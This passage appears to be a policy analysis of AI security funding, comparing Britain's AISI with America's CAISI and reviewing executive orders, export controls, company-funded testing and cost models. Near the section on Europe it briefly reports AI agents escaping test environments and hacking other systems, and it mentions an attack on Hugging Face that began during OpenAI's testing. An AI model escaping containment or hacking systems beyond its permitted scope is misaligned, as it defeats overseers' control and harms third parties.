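Britain also seems to have avoided CAISI's problem of having nobody to make the request. Narayan said the prime minister had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. According to Transformer, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### AISI and CAISI

Transformer reported in summer 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Other published figures give different ratios, mainly because only some include CAISI's temporary loan. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the October exchange rate given by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

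| AISI's yearly budget | CAISI's yearly budget | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £66 million ($88 million), 2025/26 | $15 million, including the loan | 5.9 |
| £66 million ($88 million), 2025/26 | $10 million, from Congress only | 8.8 |
| £60 million ($80 million), 2026/27 as planned | $10 million, under the 2027 stopgap | 8.0 |
| £100 million ($134 million), if the new money covers three years | $27 million, as the White House requested | 5.0 |

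So even if Congress gave CAISI everything the White House asked for, AISI would probably still have about five times as much. If CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million, AISI would have 13 times as much.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. Transformer reports that AISI is more than three times CAISI's size, and Narayan counts over a hundred technical experts at AISI. AISI therefore has more money per employee, and it spends some of its budget on computing and on researchers outside government.

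AISI also seems to have more influence than CAISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and the newer Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported problems privately. AISI works closely with the NCSC and contributes to regulation. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

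Like CAISI, AISI can't order a company to do anything. It is more dependent than CAISI in one respect, because the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. On its face, the June export order against Anthropic shut out AISI's British staff along with other foreign nationals. In October the Cabinet Office said AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers "and the US Government". A bigger budget lets AISI do more with the models it receives, but the US government could still block its access to them.

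### The European Union, Canada, Japan and China

No other government publishes a figure closely comparable to AISI's budget over the same years. Canada comes closest. Its 2024 budget gave C$50 million over five years to a Canadian AI Safety Institute (also called CAISI, like the American office), which opened that November. That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is less than Congress gives the American CAISI. The institute was a small part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, of which C$2 billion was for computing. Canada approved the money two years before Mythos, so it is not evidence of how the government responded to the 2026 jumps. Funding beyond about 2029 will need a new decision.

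The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a regulator and a centre of expertise. It had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on promoting AI or on rules for ordinary products, not on testing frontier models. Its costs are split between the Commission's staff budget and EU technology programmes, so there is no yearly total to compare with AISI's £60 million. One of the few identifiable sums is a 2025 tender of about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangers from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In February 2025, three weeks after R1, the Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. This money was for building AI rather than securing it, and much of it was supposed to come from private investors.

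Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Several ministries and agencies contribute to its work, and there is no comparable figure for its total cost. A figure is available for the government's support for AI and computer chips, which is more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) by 2030.

China publishes no figure for spending on AI security and has no single counterpart to AISI. In February 2025, Chinese universities, research institutes and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad but has no public budget. Chinese developers must have many of their models assessed before public release, so companies bear part of the cost of testing, although the official assessments focus heavily on political content. The state has put large sums into the industry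 itself, including a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Published budgets don't show whether its spending on protecting models and networks is larger than Britain's or close to nothing.

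## Rules, access agreements and company money in place of public spending

Between June and December 2026, the US government took much more control over frontier models, but Congress does not appear to have approved new money for AI security. President Trump signed an executive order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back another. AI companies paid for some protective work themselves. These measures could replace public spending, or they could create work that governments later have to pay for.

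A government under pressure has good reasons to start with rules, access agreements and company money. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, while the first regular budget request that could respond to Mythos isn't due until February 2027. Most of the cost falls on companies, through delayed releases and lost sales, so it doesn't appear in the government's budget. Companies may also accept voluntary terms because they can help write them.

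Even cheap measures meet resistance. In the spring Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, Trump then pulled a draft executive order hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that an early version gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final one gives it 30.

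### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose some of those partners. The public usually gets a model later, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

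CAISI has only a small part in this. On 5 May it announced its own agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Four weeks later, the order put the NSA in charge of the threshold and listed the Commerce Department, through NIST, among the agencies to consult.

The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would speed up the defence of civilian networks, expand services that use AI for defence, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The agency had to help the Treasury and the NSA form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. This work came two months after the White House had asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $707 million.

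The order provided no money for any of these tasks. It required the White House budget office to check whether any existing grant programmes had funds available for people developing AI that detects flaws. Everything else is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is that of publishing it, which the Department of War pays.

Just Security argues that the benchmark is a solid basis for a mandatory system, but that the administration undermined it by leaving the reviews voluntary. The benchmark may well be the most valuable part of the order. It is also the part that most needs permanent staff, because tests of hacking skill go out of date within months.

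### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, so Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

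The order of 2 June did not prevent the department's decision. It created no licensing power, but it left agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, unchanged. The department also did not use the process that the order had just started. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee at a budget hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

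On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls it had imposed by letter, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. These commitments have no end date, and the department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if it decides that Anthropic hasn't kept its promises.

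The controls may have cost Anthropic a lot. Its annualised revenue was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, the shutdown put about $230 million of sales at risk, equal to 23 years of CAISI's appropriation. The one-tenth share is a guess, and many customers will have used another Claude model instead. Customers also suffered losses, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) mentions a lawsuit over the controls by a legal technology firm.

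### Is it licensing?

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system. The government decides what standards a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and its treatment of Anthropic shows other companies what could happen if they refuse. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026)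 adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute.

Conner is largely right about the effect on companies. OpenAI had little reason to test whether the government's request was optional. But two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too.

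The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian position. It reports that Emil Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Michael is the Pentagon official who justified blacklisting Anthropic, and he is now also vice chair of a White House AI task force. Nobody has said which agency checks whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as breaking them.

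An ordinary licensing system is expensive because someone has to examine each application and defend the decision. The 2026 version avoided most of that expense by having no published criteria and no regular way to appeal. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the government relies on such blunt tools because it has no trusted, standard process for judging how dangerous a model is. It proposes a review agency established by law, which would cost far more than sending a letter.

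### What the companies paid for

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos and named its programme for early users Project Glasswing. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits alone were worth ten times CAISI's annual appropriation and were available almost immediately.

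Glasswing gave defenders a head start on fixing software that nearly everyone uses, which is a public benefit. But Anthropic chose which defenders got it. CISA had to wait, and a small water company would have depended on its suppliers to repair their products. Anthropic also stood to gain, because an organisation that spends months building its security work around one company's model may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

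The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could be worth up to £200 million, twice the lab's public funding. Credits are less useful than cash because the lab can't use them to pay biologists or buy access to a competitor's models. If the credits are valued at list price, they would also cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. The companies would be the lab's largest donors, which could create a conflict of interest if the lab ever has to judge whether their models help people make biological weapons.

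The companies have also let outsiders check their work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

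These assessors may learn things a government tester wouldn't, because they can see how a company behaves between releases. They can also publish, which the administration stopped CAISI from doing in June. But an assessor whose work depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it, even if it takes no fee. The company can also narrow the agreement next year, when the findings might be worse.

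| Measure | What it provides | Who bears most of the cost | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Government tests before release | CAISI and the companies | Either side |
| Framework under the June order | Up to 30 days of early government access | Companies, through later releases | A developer or the president |
| Export controls on one company | A halt to foreign access | The company and its customers | Commerce Department |
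| Project Glasswing | A head start on fixing flaws | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Credits for the biosecurity lab | Use of the companies' models | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors | An outside view of safety practices | The companies and the assessors | The companies |

The table suggests a problem with relying on company money in particular. Companies can most easily afford to give while investors are enthusiastic. A company short of cash would probably cut its gifts to outsiders early, and it would also be tempted to rush its own testing.

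### Do these measures replace public budgets?

The American record since June fits the idea that rules and agreements with companies take the place of public spending. The White House gave agencies new tasks and got promises from companies, but September's stopgap funding bill made no exception for AI testing. A member of Congress asked what the government has done about Mythos can now point to several measures, none of which needed a vote on spending.

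But the timing is weak evidence that these measures replaced public spending, because the budget calendar was going to keep most new money out of 2026 anyway and the White House never withdrew its request for a larger CAISI. Britain accepted the companies' credits in the same package that gave AISI another £120 million, so company money need not crowd out public money. The replacement argument will look much stronger if the White House asks in February for much less than $27 million for CAISI in 2028 and cites the NSA's reviews or the companies' own assessors as the reason.

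The opposite claim is that legal duties eventually force budgets up, because an agency can show Congress what it needs to carry them out. The "Great American AI Act", which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June, offers some support. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is five times the figure in H.R. 9363, a narrower bill that mainly gives CAISI a legal basis.

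However, a discussion draft doesn't have to stay within the House's ceiling on authorisations, so the higher figure may reflect only what the draft's sponsors wanted. When the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363 three weeks later, it added three duties to the bill but didn't add any money.

Lawmakers can also assign duties to private organisations. The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". This system would need fewer public testers, but officials would still have to decide which assessors are competent and recognise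 a catastrophic risk in time. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, called the measures "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce them.

Binding duties have become more likely since the midterms. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the Frontier Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, a subject on which few officials have expertise.

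### A review that can run out of time

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, shows how much a duty on developers depends on government staff. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

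If the NSA finishes in time, the developer generally has to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government doesn't finish, the developer may deploy anyway, according to MeriTalk.

Suppose the NSA has one team for this work and a thorough review takes it 45 days. One company submits a model, and a competitor submits another two weeks later, which is about the gap between the export order on Anthropic's models and the preview of GPT-5.6. The team finishes the first review on day 45 and starts the second. It would finish that one on day 90, which is

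90 − 14 = 76 days

after the second company submitted its model, and 16 days past the longest deadline the bill allows. The second company could release its model with the review about two-thirds done. Nobody would have broken the law.

A second team would solve this. If it had 20 people who each cost $250,000 a year (both invented figures), it would add $5 million a year to the NSA's budget. The agency could probably find that sum, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. Companies update their models often, so the number of reviews could also grow quickly, depending on how the regulations define a substantial modification.

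The team could instead do a shallower review in 20 days and meet every deadline. This failure may be more likely than a missed deadline, and it would be harder to notice.

There is a decent argument for letting a company release its model if the NSA doesn't finish reviewing it in time. Without that rule, an administration could block a company it disliked by never finishing the review, which is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But the rule also removes AI companies' reason to lobby for more reviewers, and they are the group most likely to do so. American drug companies, by contrast, can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. By 1992 they were tired of waiting years for decisions and accepted fees to pay for more reviewers.

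Chemical regulation is a less encouraging precedent. Until 2016, a US company could generally start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act before the review period ended, much as Gottheimer's bill would allow for AI models. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision first, and in the following years the agency missed its 90-day deadline for most new chemicals. Blocking products until a review is finished creates pressure for more staff, but Congress can ignore that pressure for a long time.

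Gottheimer seems to understand the problem, at least for CISA. He wants Congress to examine whether the agency has enough people and investment, and he argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. But even with more reviewers, his bill wouldn't prevent accidents during a company's own testing, because the review before deployment would come too late. The July attack on Hugging Face began during such testing at OpenAI.

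### Europe's powers and Europe's staff

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's binding AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $47 billion could be fined up to about $1.4 billion.

The EU's AI Act supports the claim that legal duties lead governments to hire staff. The Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 largely to carry out the act. But many of the office's staff work on other things, and the Commission's tender for outside help suggests that it can't do all the testing itself. Fines won't fund the missing capacity, because they normally go into the EU's general budget rather than to the office that investigated the case.

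European and American developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a staff shortage at its AI Office doesn't cause missed deadlines or a backlog of waiting companies. Instead, the office opens fewer investigations, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is because it lacks staff or because the companies are behaving well.

Its first big cases may come soon. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission will therefore need lawyers to defend its powers and engineers to work out what the agents did, and it will compete for those engineers with the companies it is investigating.

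## How much money is needed, and how it could be made to last

Most published estimates of what CAISI needs fall between $50 million and $100 million a year, five to ten times its current appropriation. They cover testing, standards and analysis, but not defending hospitals and water companies or protecting model weights, which would probably cost much more. Even $100 million is a small sum for the federal government, so the harder problems are finding people to hire and getting Congress to keep paying.

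### What an equipped testing agency would cost

In a detailed cost model, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the staff CAISI would need for each task the administration gave it in mid-2025, mainly in the White House's AI Action Plan. A "limited" CAISI with $26 million a year, almost the same as the $27 million the White House requested, could run basic tests on new models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" CAISI with $84 million could carry out every task.

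The table rebuilds the larger figure using the ratios that IFP describes.

| Part of the budget | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, setting international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal for the four workstreams | $52.0 million |
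| Support staff, one for every six to ten technical staff | $5.2–8.7 million |
| Other overhead, 10% of the staff costs above | $5.7–6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of everything above | $6.3–6.7 million |
| Computing, 8% of the same base | $5.0–5.3 million |
| Total | $74–79 million |

The ratios give a total $5 million to $10 million below $84 million. One support employee for every four technical staff would close the gap, so IFP may have counted more support staff than its description suggests.

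The number of employees and their pay affect the total most, because IFP calculates every later item as a percentage of staff costs. It assumes a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person with benefits and running costs, so $52 million pays for roughly 150 technical staff. Raising either the headcount or the cost per person by 10 percent adds about $8 million to the total, while doubling the share for computing adds only $5 million. Raising everyone's salary to $500,000, with other costs per person unchanged, would raise the total to nearly $150 million.

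IFP appears to count some overhead twice. The $350,000 already includes NIST's usual operating costs, and IFP then adds another 10 percent for overhead. Removing the extra 10 percent would save about $7 million.

The White House request would add $16 million and 34 posts, or about $470,000 per post including everything else the money buys. That is close to the figure from IFP's method, about $456,000 per employee, so the disagreement is mainly over how many employees CAISI needs.

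IFP's most doubtful assumption is that evaluations "can run for many years" before they need major updates, which would free the people who built them for other work. If other tests go out of date as fast as AISI's hacking tasks did, CAISI will have to keep rebuilding them, and $84 million will buy less than IFP expects.

### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. Current totals don't support this. OBR's *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026), from Britain's independent budget forecaster, puts British public spending at £1,449 billion in 2026/27. The US government spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal year 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). With the £60 million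 that DSIT had planned for AISI, the sum is

£60 million / £1,449 billion × $7.40 trillion ≈ $306 million.

AISI's larger 2025/26 budget of £66 million gives $337 million. A figure near $850 million appears only if the British total shrinks to the £555 billion that central government departments spend on day-to-day running costs:

£66 million / £555 billion × $7.40 trillion ≈ $880 million.

With the 2025 US total of $7.01 trillion from CBO (2025), the result is $834 million. IFP may have done something like this, but it isn't a fair comparison. The £555 billion leaves out state pensions, debt interest and investment, while the American total includes all of them. (The British total of £1,449 billion does include local councils, and the American one leaves out what states and cities spend from their own revenue. Correcting for that would raise the $306 million, but not to anywhere near $850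 million.)

Britain still devotes about 30 times as large a share of its public spending to AISI as the United States does to CAISI. But that share is a poor guide to how much money is needed, because countries have the same few frontier models to test, whatever their total public spending.

### Other estimates

| Proposal | Yearly amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House request | $27 million | April 2026, four days before Mythos |
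| Center for a New American Security | $59.2 million | November 2025 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | March 2026, a week before Mythos |
| IFP, equipped CAISI | $84 million | After Mythos |
| Representative Obernolte | About $100 million | July 2026 |

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, budgets for 100 employees at $342,000 each, including ten cyber experts and ten biology experts. The other $25 million would pay for contracts, grants, events, travel and computing. The report proposes far fewer staff than IFP does, but two to three times as much outside work.

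*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) makes the America First Policy Institute's case, in which CAISI would help other agencies with technical problems, track foreign AI, write standards and act as a "front door" for companies that want something from the government. The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte told a hearing that the real need would be closer to $100 million "when the dust settles", FedScoop reported. At IFP's cost per employee, that would pay for about 220 people.

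The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, is another supporter on the right. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in its magazine City Journal, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. A narrow mission saves money. If CAISI did only the work in IFP's two largest workstreams, which cover evaluations, standards and monitoring, the same ratios would give $55 million to $58 million, close to Egan and colleagues' figure.

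Two of the three largest proposals either predate Mythos or cover the cost of tasks that predate it. They are better evidence that CAISI was already underfunded than of how much Mythos increased its funding needs.

### Objections to spending more

CAISI would struggle to hire 150 people. Mahmood puts its full-time staff at 20 to 30. The highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses can't normally raise anyone's pay above $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. If Congress suddenly raised CAISI's budget to $84 million, the office would probably leave much of the money unspent or lower its hiring standards.

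This is a good argument for raising the budget in steps, but a weak one for leaving it at $10 million. AISI has recruited more than a hundred technical experts, and CAISI's small team is well regarded. CAISI could also buy computing and outside research without hiring many people. Delay would also make later hiring harder, since new staff need experienced colleagues to learn from. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

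Others would leave testing to industry, which has the models, the computing power and most of the experts. IFP partly agrees, and assigns few staff to tests of general ability because companies already do these well. But companies can't see most classified information about weapons, and they have little reason to publish bad news about their own products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by testers they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

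The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee independent auditors, though companies wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations, Transformer reports. Either plan would leave fewer testers on the public payroll, but the quality of the remaining officials would matter more, because one bad decision about an auditor could affect many models.

The companies could also capture the agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and prescribe standards. Some remedies for the hiring problem would make capture more likely. Experts on short "tours of duty" may expect to return to the companies they test. Mahmood's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private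 jobs. CAISI would at least have to keep reservists away from their employers' models and those of close competitors.

People on both sides of politics fear political capture. Mahmood wants Congress to bar CAISI from diversity work that a future administration might assign it, while critics of the present administration worry about White House influence over its findings. A law requiring CAISI to publish its results, except for dangerous details, would help with both problems and cost almost nothing.

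More government funding could also speed up the AI race. Some of the proposed work is openly competitive. Mahmood wants CAISI to help American industry win, and IFP's plan includes promoting American standards abroad. The direct effect would be tiny, because $84 million is less than a thousandth of yearly private investment in American AI. The indirect effect could be larger if officials used CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models to argue for less caution. Congress could limit this risk by funding CAISI to do testing and leaving export promotion to the rest of the Commerce Department.

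### Ways to keep the money coming

An authorising law such as H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the administration weakened the office in 2026 without abolishing it. To prevent such weakening, a law would also need to give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish its results.

Congress can also provide money for longer than a year. A multi-year appropriation lets an agency commit the money over several years, and an advance appropriation becomes available in a later fiscal year. Both would let CAISI keep paying staff during a shutdown. But a later Congress can take the money back, as it did with part of Project BioShield's, and inflation can reduce what it buys. Britain's fixed spending plans are exposed to inflation in the same way. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts inflation of 3.5 percent in 2027, up from the 2 percent forecast in March,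 and estimates that higher inflation has cut the value of departments' original spending limits by £7 billion a year.

Fees on developers would grow with the industry and wouldn't depend on public alarm. The $84 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annualised revenue that Anthropic alone had reached by May. Fees work badly with voluntary testing, though, because a company could avoid paying by not submitting its model. Developers of free Chinese models would pay nothing, although CAISI would still need to test them. Appropriators might also cut CAISI's regular budget as fees came in. The law on drug fees guards against this by letting the Food and Drug Administration collect them only while Congress keeps the agency's regular funding above a set minimum. An agency that depends on fees may still become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

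A NIST foundation would be a non-profit that accepts money from companies and philanthropists to support the agency's work. The EPIC Act, which members of Congress have introduced twice, would create one. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects more flexibly than a federal office can, but IFP acknowledges that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. The most likely donors include the companies whose models CAISI tests. Excluding those companies would protect CAISI's independence but would probably leave the foundation with much less money.

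Congress could approve an emergency fund before the next jump in AI capability. A 2021 law did this for cyberattacks by providing $100 million over five years, which CISA can use once the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident. A similar fund for AI could pay for extra testers and computing within days. Congress would have difficulty deciding what should release the money. If the law required damage, Mythos would not have qualified. The law could instead release the money after a test result, such as a model completing a long attack that no earlier model had finished. Even then, an official could delay the declaration to avoid alarming people, and if the fund sat unused for years, appropriators would be tempted to spend the money elsewhere.

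The Commerce Department has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund could pay for computers for CAISI but not for permanent staff. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them. IFP considers this a small stopgap, but it might help CAISI beyond the money it brings in, because agencies that rely on its tests in ordinary years have a reason to defend its budget.

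Special hiring powers would help CAISI keep its staff. Agencies can already hire technical AI staff through 2028 without most of the usual procedures, which speeds up selection but doesn't attract more candidates. "Critical position pay" can exceed the $250,600 limit if the government's personnel office agrees. Mahmood also proposes letting each agency head hire up to 20 AI experts on the flexible terms the Pentagon uses. Twenty would be a lot for CAISI at its current size, but only about an eighth of the technical staff in IFP's larger plan.

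The US Tech Force, which places technical staff in agencies for one or two years, attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so pay evidently doesn't deter everyone. But if CAISI filled 150 technical posts with people on two-year terms, it would have to replace about 75 a year.

Several of these measures need a new law, which the president could veto. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests using must-pass legislation. That could work better for a law authorising CAISI, which already has support from both parties, than for fees that companies would fight.

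### A single grant or a yearly budget

Suppose Congress has to choose between giving a testing office $100 million once and giving it $30 million a year for five years. The yearly budget costs $50 million more in total, so the fair comparison is what each dollar buys. All of these assumptions are illustrative:

- an employee costs $450,000 in the first year, including a share of contracts and computing, and 3 percent more each year after that
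- the office starts with no staff and can fill every post it can afford
- it spends the grant evenly over three years, because the alarm is recent and managers want quick results
- 30 percent of staff leave each year under the grant and 15 percent under the yearly budget, because people on temporary money look for other jobs sooner.

"Experienced" staff are those who have been there for at least a year.

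| Year | Staff under the grant | Of whom experienced | Staff under the yearly budget | Of whom experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 52 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 63 | 55 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 53 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 52 |

The grant pays for 216 years of work and the yearly budget for about 314, which is almost the same per dollar. But for every $100 million, the yearly budget buys about 145 years of work by experienced staff, against 102 from the grant. Much of this advantage depends on the invented rates at which staff leave. If 15 percent of staff left each year in both cases, the advantage would shrink from about 42 percent to 17 percent.

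A yearly budget fixed at $30 million would fund 67 posts in the first year but, because of inflation, only 59 or 60 by the fifth. Keeping all 67 would take $33.8 million that year.

The office could make the grant last five years by spending $20 million a year, which would pay for 44 people at first and 39 at the end. For most of that time, it would have a large unspent balance that Congress or the White House could take for another emergency.

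A single grant is better suited to things the office buys once, such as secure rooms or a first set of tests, provided the money doesn't have to be repaid. Egan and colleagues point out that money from the Technology Modernization Fund usually has to be repaid within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 percent of the $10 million meant for CAISI and had repaid 20 percent. Egan and colleagues could not tell which account the repayments came from, so CAISI may have been repaying the one-time money from its regular budget.
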